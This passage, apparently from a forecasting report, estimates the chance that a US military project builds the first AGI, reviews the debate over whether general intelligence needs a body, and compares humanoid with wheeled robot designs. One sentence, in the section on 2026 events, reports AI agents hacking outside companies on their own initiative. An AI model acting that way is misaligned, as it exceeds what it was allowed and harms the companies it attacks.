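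*Review article*, published in an economics journal, calls the book's research too casual to support its conclusions and notes that it covers only the United States after the Second World War. Nobody can observe how quickly computers would have developed without military funding, so any estimate of the delay is partly guesswork. A study of six successes also gives little evidence of how often military programmes fail, since it would leave out failures such as DARPA's attempt at machine intelligence in the 1980s.

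Ruttan thought military purchasing was unlikely to become an important source of revolutionary technology again without a major war, because American industry had changed. According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, he also asked whether it would take a war, or the threat of one, to raise enough money and talent for new general-purpose technologies. AI companies have attracted both in peacetime, with money from investors and ordinary customers. So even if Ruttan's history is accurate, his argument is a good reason to expect armed forces to influence AI, but a much weaker reason to expect them to build the first AGI.

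### Working out the probability

Estimating how likely a military project is to be first requires the chance that the government leads and the chance that a security agency is in charge if it does. Both probabilities can be taken from either the workshop or the past record. In the past record, the second is 77%, the average military or intelligence share of the government-led cases. The organisers had not calculated this figure by the time of the workshop, so the participants never saw it.

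| Basis | Government leads | Security agency controls it, if so | Military project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 34% | 46% | about 16% |
| Forecasters | 28% | 40% | about 11% |
| Policy experts | 40% | 53% | about 21% |
| Past record | 59% | 77% | about 45% |

The 45% is the least reliable of these results. It has all the problems of the reference classes, and it combines the calculator's prediction with a plain average. Using plain averages for both numbers would give 40%. The participants saw the record on government leadership and still gave a much lower forecast, because they thought the present situation was different. They might have raised their 46% if they had seen the 77%, but probably not to 77%.

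The results for the participants are approximate too, because the average of several products usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose one person gives the two questions 10% and 20%, and another gives them 60% and 70%. The averages are 35% and 45%, which multiply to about 16%. But the first person's own answers imply a 2% chance of a military project and the second's imply 42%, and the average of those is 22%. If the second answers were swapped, so that the person who doubted a government project was the one who expected military control of it, the average would be 9.5%. In general:

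average of (p × q) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q

Here p is a person's answer to the first question and q is the same person's answer to the second. The covariance is positive if people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the other. The experts gave higher averages than the forecasters on both questions, so the true figure might be slightly above 16%. This adjustment matters much less than the participants' uncertainty. Even if the 46% is exactly right, multiplying it by the ends of their average range, 11% and 61%, gives 5% and 28%.

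All the figures also apply only if the United States builds the first AGI, so a worldwide estimate has to include military projects elsewhere. If the United States had an 80% chance of being first, and the first project had a 16% chance of being military if it was American and a 30% chance if it was not, the total would be 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 19%. As long as the United States remains the favourite, the American figure largely determines the total.

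### What do other forecasters think?

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, have consistently been lower. When the institute wrote up its workshop, the forecast was a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop the first transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution). By July 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) was 15%, compared with 76% for a for-profit group.

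An early version of Metaculus' separate question on AGI, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021), gave a government project a 10% chance of being first. The forecast was 11% in July 2025 and still 11% in late October 2026, when for-profit companies were at 87%. If the workshop's 46% for military control also applied here, a military project would have about a 5% chance.

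The Metaculus question covers governments everywhere and doesn't require AGI to arrive by 2035, so its 11% and the workshop's 34% aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference is too large for the wording alone to explain. The workshop's participants spent three hours on the question and looked at past cases. More people have answered on Metaculus, but only 97, and they have little reason to update their answers because the question doesn't close until 2099. The forecast may have stayed at 11% because users think recent events don't change the odds, or because few of them have revisited the question.

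Two more Metaculus forecasts suggest why its users favour companies. In late October 2026, their median date for the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project to build AGI was February 2028, and their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, less than three years later. The atomic bomb took about three years even from the army's takeover in mid-1942, so an AGI project would have to move faster to be first, while companies continued their own work. However, the ranges around both dates are wide, and different numbers of users answered the two questions.

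There is little evidence that anyone can forecast well whether a military project will produce AGI first. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have no resolved AGI forecasts to check their methods against. They also find that well-informed people often disagree even when they share the same definition and data, as participants did in the workshop they describe. They advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, not as precise odds. Only two studies provide evidence that workshops of this kind work over decades.

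### Should the events of 2026 change the estimate?

The workshop's participants thought a disaster or security scare could push the government into taking over an AI project. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own initiative. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed a letter calling for slower progress, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). In September, the leading developers agreed with the White House to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. This voluntary agreement gave the government more information about private projects but no ownership of them, so the first big shock led to closer supervision rather than a government project.

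The president's choice of his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, to lead AI policy is the strongest reason to raise the estimate. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica* compares the choice to Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to give the atomic bomb to the army. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the defence secretary belongs to Clayton's Super Intelligence Force and that the Pentagon's research chief is one of its three vice chairs. If the government did start a project, security officials would already be in a good position to run it, so military control of such a project is more likely than it was in 2025.

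Clayton, though, wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. His priorities are to decide how companies should report incidents and to make them repair any harm, without holding back their work. He has been talking about how to police companies that are already building the technology, whereas no company was building an atomic bomb when Roosevelt gave the job to the army.

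The government's closest thing to a joint AI project is the Genesis Mission, a civilian Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science. Townhall reports that several developers have promised it $2.4 billion of computing. The programme resembles the consortium that the workshop's participants thought most likely, and it could grow into one. But it isn't meant to train the first AGI, and the sum is about 0.3% of what the four largest data-centre operators plan to invest this year. If it did become an AGI project, an energy agency would probably run it, which would make the builder claim false.

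The Pentagon has become more experienced at using companies' AI. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that more than half of the Pentagon's staff, about 1.7 million people, actively use its chatbot site. After its dispute with Anthropic, it planned to have all its classified AI work on other companies' models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If the Pentagon can replace a supplier within months, it has less need to build its own model. It could still decide that depending on any company is too risky, and the dispute gave it a reason to think so.

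Public debate has become more open to drastic measures. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to a few rich owners. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees and treats such demands as a familiar reaction to new technology. Townhall reports that in a September poll, most Americans favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. But people who favour a halt may not want the armed forces to take over the work.

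Lack of time is the biggest obstacle to a military project being first. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Four of the workshop's participants had already cited short timelines as a reason to doubt a government project, and more than a year later no such project has publicly begun. If the companies slowed down, officials would have more time to start one, but so far officials have written rules and bought products instead.

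These developments make security officials more likely to control a government project, but they also make such a project less likely to finish first. The second effect seems larger, because a project that starts too late will fail no matter who runs it. A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore perhaps around 10%, somewhat below the workshop's 16%, with a reasonable range of 5% to 20%. If the US government decided to train its own model, all of these figures would quickly become too low.

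## Does general intelligence need a body?

The claim that the first AGI will be housed in non-humanoid machines assumes it will have a body. Researchers have disagreed about whether general intelligence needs one since before the field of AI had a name, and they have defended three main views.

The strongest view is that general intelligence requires a body, because no system could develop it without sensing the physical world and acting in it. If so, an AGI could not exist only on servers, and whether the first one is housed in a non-humanoid machine would depend only on that machine's shape.

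A more moderate view is that a body helps with training but isn't essential. If so, organisations with many robots, vehicles or drones, possibly including armed forces, would have an advantage in building AGI. But the finished system could run in a data centre without a body.

Others think developers can produce general intelligence without a body, and that a body only lets it act in the physical world. On this view, an AGI would get a body only if its owner wanted it to do physical work. It might spend months writing software or sorting intelligence reports before it controlled a drone. If the AGI is judged by its first regular work, the claim that it will be housed in non-humanoid machines would then be false.

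### Turing's two routes

Alan Turing's 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery* described two ways to build a thinking machine. The first was to replace every part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers and wheels. A computer too large to fit inside the robot would control it from a distance. *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes the robot as a humanoid that might learn for itself by roaming the countryside. The second way was to build a "brain" more or less without a body.

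The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, writes that Turing thought building a robot was probably the "sure" way to succeed, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. Turing suggested starting a bodiless brain on games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Much of AI's first decade went into games, translation and mathematics, and the whole list is close to what the best language models do well today. Turing chose the bodiless route because it was convenient in 1948, and he didn't claim that a body was irrelevant.

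### Brooks's case for robots

Brooks spent much of his career arguing for the other route. When Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, set out his case, most AI programs reasoned with symbols, such as a word for each object and a rule for each relationship. His argument has four steps:

1. The symbols mean nothing to the program. Only the person watching knows what they stand for.
2. No single description of the world suits every task. In a classic puzzle, a monkey has to climb on a box to reach some bananas, so a program needs to know only where the boxes and bananas are. To decide whether the bananas are rotten, it would need a very different description.
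3. An intelligent system must therefore get what it needs from the world itself, through sensors, and act through motors. Typed input and output don't count, because they have no connection to the physical world.
4. Sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence. Reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

He supports the last step with the history of life. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, but people have been writing for less than 5,000 years. Almost all of evolutionary history therefore went into developing the ability to move around and survive, and very little into language or expert knowledge.

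Brooks also built robots to test his method. The first, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest steered it away from obstacles, the next sent it in a new random direction every ten seconds, and the top one steered it toward distant places its sonar had detected. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry could chase a moving object without hitting it, using a single chip with 256 logic gates. None of these robots planned from a detailed central model of its surroundings, because Brooks thought the world was "its own best model". James Albus's design for the Army's vehicles was almost the opposite, because every unit in it kept a model of the world.

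In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard argue that the body does some of the work people usually credit to the brain. Engineers have built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer, because the swing of their legs keeps them going. A good body can greatly reduce the computing a system needs, but that doesn't show that a system with plenty of computing power needs a body.

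Brooks's argument has a similar gap. His robots showed that a machine can get around without a central model, but not that it has to get around before it can do mathematics. How long evolution took to produce an ability is also a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Evolution could only modify creatures that were already surviving and reproducing, while a programmer can start from books that people have written. Brooks considered the objection that symbols were the real breakthrough and that AI researchers could start from there, but replied that robots relying on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. This is good evidence about how to build robots, but weak evidence about a system that never has to move.

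Brooks later tried to get from simple robots to human thought. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned a humanoid robot called Cog, with vision, hearing and skilled hands, that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experience. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, reports that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who worked on the project, blamed a shortage of graduate students and said progress had been real but slow. One underfunded project on 1990s computers can't refute the theory, but it left the theory without its main demonstration.

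### Why walking is harder than algebra

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

His explanation also starts with evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the effort. To pick up a wet glass, a person has to judge its shape, weight and slipperiness and adjust their grip within a fraction of a second. Nobody can describe these steps well enough for a programmer to copy them. Algebra feels difficult because it is recent, but its rules are written down.

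People have drawn opposite conclusions from Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier to build into machines than movement. Brooks cited Moravec's view that mobility, sharp vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence, and took it as a reason to work on these harder abilities first. But if reasoning is easier, developers might finish it first, and the first system to match people at cognitive work could exist for some time before anyone had a capable body to put it in. Moravec's observation is therefore at least as good a reason to doubt the claim about non-humanoid machines as to believe it.

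Some bodies are also harder to control than others. A drone in open sky has few objects to handle, so an AGI could control one long before it could use a pair of hands.

### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

Dreyfus reached a conclusion similar to Brooks's by a different argument. He had criticised AI since the 1960s, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, thought a few million stored facts would give a computer common sense, but Dreyfus thought the real problem was knowing which facts mattered.

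Almost any fact about a situation could matter, so a program needs some way to pick out the relevant ones. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the race might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that normally matter there. But the program would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and so on without end.

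According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they don't search through stored facts. As they gain experience, the things that matter start to stand out. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but notices when the room is too warm and opens a window. What stands out depends on a person's needs, size, ways of moving, pleasures, pains and culture. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if its program included a model of "a body very much like ours", and he thought nobody had a chance of building such a program.

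Even if Dreyfus is right, his argument does little to support the forecast, because it requires only a model of a body, which could be a simulation on a server. The body also has to resemble a human one, so an AI whose experience came from flying a drone might find the wrong things significant. Brooks's argument fits the forecast better, since any machine with suitable sensors and motors would do. But Dreyfus thought Brooks's robots had avoided the problem of relevance without solving it, because they responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, more like ants than people.

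Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus's earlier work treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. Language models have made this objection much stronger. Nobody gave them a list of rules for relevance, yet they can usually explain why an allergy might matter to a racehorse. They sometimes miss relevant facts, but they don't choose facts by looking up one stored description after another, so the endless regress doesn't arise in the same way.

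### Can a machine understand "apple" without ever seeing one?

Brooks's argument relies on the idea that concepts need grounding, meaning a connection to the things they refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known version of this idea in 1990. He compared a system with only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead to more characters that the learner didn't understand.

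For this to show that AGI needs a body, three things must be true. Understanding a word must require a connection to something other than words. Only perception and action must be able to provide that connection. And the system must have to perceive and act itself, because otherwise it could rely on what people have seen and done.

In *Post-Embodied AI* (2004), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel gives an example of why words alone might not be enough. Cyc, a very large database of common sense, had 14 definitions of "in" written in formal logic. Goertzel thought none quite captured the meaning, which people learn from thousands of cases of one thing being inside another. A child who has put toys in boxes and feet in shoes can recognise a new case without a definition.

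In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) consider the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer may depend on who owns the banana, whether the person has an allergy and whether the fruit is made of wax. Even if ripeness is the only issue, they argue, any explanation eventually depends on people having eaten bananas of a similar colour without harm.

This example shows that somebody must have eaten a banana, but it didn't have to be the machine. People often rely on other people's experience. A doctor can treat malaria without having had it, and people born blind can talk sensibly about colour. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so they may get much of their grounding second-hand. Many models also learn from images and sound, which link them to the world beyond words, although they don't touch or move anything.

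A defender of grounding can reply that the doctor has at least been ill with something and that people born blind still have their other senses, while a system with no experience of its own is a more extreme case. The reply is fair, but nobody has demonstrated that general intelligence needs a body, so that remains only a possibility.

### A body as a source of training

Goertzel took a moderate view. He divided the creation of AGI into building a "baby mind" and teaching it. He thought neither step strictly required a body, but that having one made the teaching so much easier that it would be foolish to do without it. A robot or simulated body would provide abundant examples of objects, space and time, and would let the system practise planning in messy situations where nobody had defined all the conditions in advance.

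Goertzel expected teaching a program through conversation alone to be painfully slow. The internet already contained a huge amount of common sense, but a program needed common sense to understand language well enough to extract that knowledge. Developers have since avoided this problem by training language models to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, so that the models acquire language and common sense together. A body could still be useful, but one of Goertzel's main reasons for wanting one is now much weaker.

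Software can also provide some of the benefits of a body, as Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks. He proposed that researchers use operating systems and databases as real environments for AI, where experiments cost less and need less specialised skill than in robotics. A program can delete a file or send a query, see what happens and try something else, so an AI could learn by acting without entering the physical world.

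Tan and Jaiswal define embodiment as engaging with a physical or virtual environment through sensing and movement, so a simulated body would meet their requirement. A simulated drone would not satisfy the claim about non-humanoid machines, however, because it is still a program on a server.

If bodies do help with training, armed forces could supply data from their large fleets of drones and vehicles, which record their surroundings and movements. These recordings would be useful for teaching an AI to fly or drive, but much less so for teaching it law, medicine or chemistry. Carmakers and warehouse companies collect similar data, so the military advantage is probably small.

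### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

In the 2009 survey by Goertzel and colleagues, all but a few of the 21 AGI specialists thought robotics was probably unnecessary, so most rejected the strongest of the three views. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen of the 21 were active in AI research. Everyone answered a standard set of questions, followed by individual follow-up questions.

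The respondents had thought about AGI more than most people had in 2009, but there were only 21 of them, and attendees at a robotics conference might have answered differently. AI Impacts notes that people who attend AGI conferences are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

Survey respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to seem human, came from an open-source project, the US military or a company. Four people put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same estimate for all three, so most thought the builder would affect the danger.

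The survey respondents' views on funding are more relevant to a military crash programme. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that they doubted massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year, they moved their predicted dates by only a few years, though some saw $1 billion instead because of a typing error. Many thought progress depended on breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and several mentioned Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning.

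The success of very large and expensive language models suggests that the respondents underestimated the importance of money. This is a reason to be cautious about their other answers, but their opinion that robotics was unnecessary has held up better so far.

### How far models have got without bodies

Mathematics is the clearest example. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is strong evidence against the idea that advanced reasoning must develop from bodily skill.

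The success of machines without bodies at intellectual tasks is limited evidence about whether general intelligence needs a body. Chess programs have played at a superhuman level for decades but can do little else, and Tan and Jaiswal argue that high scores on difficult intellectual tests don't make a system general.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of this because it requires a model to learn something new. The model enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, which the foundation uses to compare models fairly. It scored 99.9% with extra software OpenAI designed to manage what the model kept in view. The foundation said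 it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Learning by trial and error is one of the main things a body is supposed to provide, but Astra did a good deal of it in games on a screen. The large difference between its two scores suggests that keeping track of information was a bigger obstacle than lacking a body. Lasting memory was also GPT-5's most obvious gap on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability scale, and there is no clear reason why a robot arm would provide it. Still, the games are much simpler than a kitchen or a street, and until a system without a body reaches full AGI, nobody can rule out that the last missing ability needs one.

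Machines have made less progress on physical tasks. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, research teams trained a simulated robot to do 50 household jobs. The winning team scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished jobs. A typical adult could do most of the jobs without training. The result is a year old, and its scale isn't comparable to FrontierMath's.

Brooks (2025) predicts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that current humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands skilfully, despite the hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars investors are spending to train them. He has been equally sceptical of bodiless AI for decades. His prediction is about hands, so it doesn't rule out an AGI in a drone or a truck.

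So far, the evidence fits the outlet view best. Developers first built models that could reason and write, and robotics researchers then adapted similar models to control machines. In *AI Robots and Humanoid AI*, a 2024 review of the field, Cao describes humanoid robots as platforms for deploying AI of every level, up to AGI and beyond. Few humanoid robots used large language models at the time. He also says that making a robot look human does not make it generally intelligent.

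### Must "full" AGI include physical skill?

The definitions from METR and from Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, used a much broader standard. Under its definition, high-level machine intelligence is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A model that could prove new theorems but couldn't fold a shirt would not meet this standard. The survey also asked about folding laundry, driving trucks and performing surgery.

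The best reason to leave physical skill out of a definition of general intelligence is that people don't count it as part of each other's intelligence. Someone who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent, even though they can no longer do most physical jobs. By the same reasoning, lacking hands wouldn't make a system less intelligent if it could explain exactly how to repair an engine.

Tan and Jaiswal reply that vision and language could be excluded in the same way, until only abstract reasoning remained. They add that even abstract plans depend on physical facts. A system can't plan a route for a large robot, for example, unless it knows which doorways are high enough and which floors will bear the weight. They also think most careful researchers won't accept that a system is AGI until it has controlled a robot in ordinary, unpredictable surroundings for a long time. That may be true,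 but a system could be generally intelligent before it had convinced anyone.

A test can separate physical understanding from physical skill. Suppose a model watched through a camera on a technician's helmet and told the technician, step by step, how to repair a machine that neither had seen before. If the repair failed because the model misjudged which parts would bend or break, the model would lack an understanding that most adults have, and it would be reasonable to say it wasn't full AGI. If it could guide the technician through such repairs as well as an expert could, it would lack only the hands to do them itself.

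If AGI requires understanding but not physical skill, the first one will probably run on servers at first, because developers already build and sell their most capable models there. It could get a body soon afterwards, especially if its owner already had drones or vehicles to connect it to. If the definition includes every physical job, the first AGI would arrive later and would certainly have a body, because it would have to match human dexterity as well as human reasoning. A drone alone would not qualify because it cannot fold laundry or perform surgery.

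## If AI is given a body, should it have a human shape?

An AGI could start out on servers and get a body later, when its owner wanted physical work done. A machine designed for a single job usually does that job best. A dishwasher cleans plates better than a robot with a sponge would, and a drone can look over a hill without climbing it. A humanoid is justified only if it can do many jobs well enough in surroundings built for people. That depends on how much energy the human shape uses, how often it falls or needs repair, how much it costs, and whether robots can learn to use human-like hands.

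### How much energy does walking take?

Engineers compare the efficiency of moving machines using the cost of transport:

cost of transport = power / (mass × gravity × speed)

The units cancel out, which makes it possible to compare a toy with a truck. A lower number is better.

Suppose a 70 kg humanoid draws 500 watts while walking at 1.4 metres per second, a normal human pace. Its cost of transport is 500 / (70 × 9.8 × 1.4), or about 0.52, and a one-kilowatt-hour battery would run it for two hours. If wheels cut that figure to 0.1, the robot would need only 96 watts and could run for about ten hours.

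These numbers are assumptions, and measurements are mixed. *Zippy* (2025), a paper about a tiny two-legged robot, cites a minimum of 0.19 for an earlier walking robot called Ranger, which is lower than the figure for a walking person. Legs therefore don't necessarily waste energy, although Ranger's designers aimed for efficiency and most humanoids have to do much more than walk.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WaveForward*, compared legs with wheels on the same machine by fitting a four-legged robot with unpowered casters. The robot pushed itself along by twisting its legs, like a skater. They report that rolling lowered its cost of transport (the energy used per unit of weight and distance) compared with moving on its legs, and the largest reduction was 89.1%.

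The table applies these numbers to the 70 kg machine, still moving at 1.4 metres per second. The results are only a rough guide, since a saving on a small four-legged robot may not carry over to a large humanoid.

| Cost of transport | Basis | Time on 1 kWh | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Assumed humanoid, walking | 2 hours | 10 km |
| 0.19 | Ranger's measured minimum | 5½ hours | 28 km |
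| 0.10 | Assumed machine on wheels | 10 hours | 52 km |
| 0.06 | The assumed humanoid with an 89.1% saving | 18 hours | 92 km |

The cost of transport also leaves out the energy a robot uses while standing still. A robot that works at a bench all day barely travels, and most of its energy goes into moving its arms, running its computers and keeping its balance. *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that flat feet give a humanoid a steady base that takes up little floor. The team's robot, 1.3 metres tall and 31 kg, can use its wheels as feet by standing on their flat sides, or turn them upright and roll. Some of the team work for Agibot, a Chinese humanoid maker, so even people in the humanoid business see a reason to add wheels.

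### A contest between shapes

In June 2015 DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California. DARPA had organised the contest after the Fukushima nuclear accident, to encourage the development of robots that could work in disaster areas. Twenty-three teams entered, with robots of very different shapes. Each robot worked partly by itself and partly under the control of distant operators, and had an hour to complete eight tasks:

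1. drive a small vehicle
2. get out of it
3. open a door and go through
4. turn a valve
5. cut a hole in a wall with a power drill
6. do a surprise task, which in the winning run was to move a plug from one socket to another
7. cross rubble or rough ground
8. climb stairs

Almost everything on the course was designed for people, which should have favoured humanoids. Robohub lists the top six teams.

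| Place | Team | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST (South Korea) | Humanoid with wheels on its knees | Eight tasks in 44 minutes |
| 2 | IHMC (Florida) | Two-legged Atlas humanoid | Eight tasks in 50 minutes |
| 3 | Carnegie Mellon | CHIMP, with arms, legs and tank-like tracks | Eight tasks in 55 minutes |
| 4 | NimbRo (Germany) | Momaro, with wheeled legs and two arms | Seven tasks in 34 minutes |
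| 5 | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | RoboSimian, with four limbs | Seven tasks in 48 minutes |
| 6 | MIT | Two-legged Atlas humanoid | Seven tasks in 50 minutes |

KAIST won $2 million with a humanoid robot that changed shape when that helped, in ways a person couldn't. According to IEEE Spectrum, the team's leader, Jun Ho Oh, thought walking on two legs was still too unstable, because one mistake could be catastrophic. His robot knelt and rolled wherever it could. It opened the door and turned the valve on its knees, and stood up only for tasks such as reaching the high socket and climbing the stairs. It climbed the stairs backwards with its upper body turned 180 degrees, so that its knees did not block its view of its feet.

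Robots with wheels or tracks could still fall, however. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, draws on videos and reports from many of the teams. It found that CHIMP and another robot with wheels or tracks fell, and that the KAIST and NimbRo robots nearly did. Most humanoids fell too. CHIMP got up again, but no two-legged robot that fell did. The only team that tried every task without a fall or a rescue by people used a two-legged Atlas, which scored 14 of a possible 16 points over two days, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. It worked slowly, finishing its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit. Atkeson and several of his co-authors belonged to that team, so they had a reason to defend two-legged robots.

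Parts of the course also suited wheels. Teams could choose between loose debris and tilted cinder blocks. The wheeled robots took the debris, and the two-legged robots that got that far took the blocks. Momaro was the fastest of the robots that completed seven tasks, but it did not attempt the stairs in the finals. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) says the team ran short of development time, and that Momaro later climbed stairs in the laboratory in 149 seconds. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that combinations of legs and wheels did very well on flat floors with light debris, but they leave open which combination would work best in a collapsed building.

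Human error makes the ranking a less reliable guide to which shape works best. Operators on all six top teams made serious mistakes that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues initially thought the robots were the problem but came to think it was the operators. An AGI controlling the same machines might avoid many of those mistakes, which would help the less stable designs most.

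### Have humanoids become steadier?

Progress on legged humanoids was slow at first. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes tests of a humanoid on tasks for dealing with improvised bombs. In 33 timed runs, the robot succeeded 19 times, fell ten times, and four times got its legs into a position it couldn't walk out of. A few years later, teams in the Avatar XPRIZE competed with remotely controlled robots. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that the only humanoids that didn't fall were those with wheels instead of legs.

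More recent results are better. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes a decade of work at IHMC, the institute that came second in 2015. In 2021 its Atlas took 106 seconds to get through a pull door. In 2024 a newer humanoid, Nadia, went through a push-bar door in 14 seconds. Pulling is harder because the robot has to stay clear of the door as it swings, so the times aren't directly comparable. Nadia also tried three doors in a row that year and fell after opening the third.

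By April 2026 another IHMC humanoid, Alex, had approached and opened a push door 11 times in a row and a pull door 12 times in a row. These runs are too short to rule out a high failure rate. If attempts are independent, a robot that fails 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The results show that a humanoid can now open a familiar door fairly dependably in a laboratory, but not that it could work unattended for a month.

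A full-sized humanoid can hurt someone if it falls, even though a small one can seem harmless. Brooks explains that doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, so its motors need about eight times as much energy to correct a stumble. It also falls from twice the height, so it would hit the ground with about 16 times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized robot that is walking. One reader of his essay suggested that a falling robot should cut the power to its motors, but Brooks replied that its limbs would already be moving fast and would keep moving. Another reader, who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, said that factories can keep robots behind barriers, as they do with other industrial machines. That works in a factory, but not in a home or a ship's crowded corridor.

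Complicated machines also break down more often. Atkeson and colleagues say that their Atlas ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and that its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. KAIST's robot had 33 motors, and Oh put its cost at $500,000 to $1 million. Prices have since fallen. In 2024 the Chinese company Unitree launched its small G1 humanoid at about $16,000, though a cheap robot isn't necessarily useful. Brooks doubts that robot prices can keep falling the way computer chip prices have, because a robot needs enough metal and motor power to lift real objects. In remarks quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he guesses that robots doing such work might eventually become four times cheaper. A simpler machine would benefit from many of the same savings and still have fewer parts to buy and repair.

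### Why build a humanoid at all?

Stairs, ladders, door handles, driving seats and drills are designed for people of roughly the same height with two hands. Changing a shipyard or a power station to suit wheeled robots could cost more than the robots. A humanoid robot could in principle take over a job without any changes to the building. Calvert says this would be valuable in shipyards, energy sites, construction sites and factories. The same argument applies to armed forces, whose ships, vehicles and bases are full of hatches, ladders and controls made for people.

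A humanoid could also spend more of its time working than a specialised machine. Suppose a small workshop has ten different jobs, each taking an hour a day. Ten specialised machines would each stand idle for 23 hours a day. One humanoid could do all ten jobs, and might be the better purchase even if it took twice as long over each. Its maker could sell the same model to thousands of workshops and spread the design costs over all of them. The chief executive of Figure, an American humanoid company, makes this case, contrasting millions of specialised robots with "one humanoid robot with a general interface".

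The third advantage is training data, because there is far more video of people using their hands than of robots using theirs. Figure argues that because its robots see and move roughly as people do, they can learn directly from everyday video. Tesla has workers wear a helmet and backpack fitted with five cameras while they do chores such as folding T-shirts, and uses the videos to train its Optimus humanoid. It is much less obvious how a machine with three arms and a suction cup should copy human movements.

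These arguments are weaker for AGI than its range of abilities might suggest, because software can move from one machine to another. One AGI could drive a truck in the morning and operate a crane in the afternoon, or run copies of itself in both at once. It would need a humanoid body only where no simpler machine could do the work, or where keeping several machines would cost too much.

### Can humanoids learn to use their hands?

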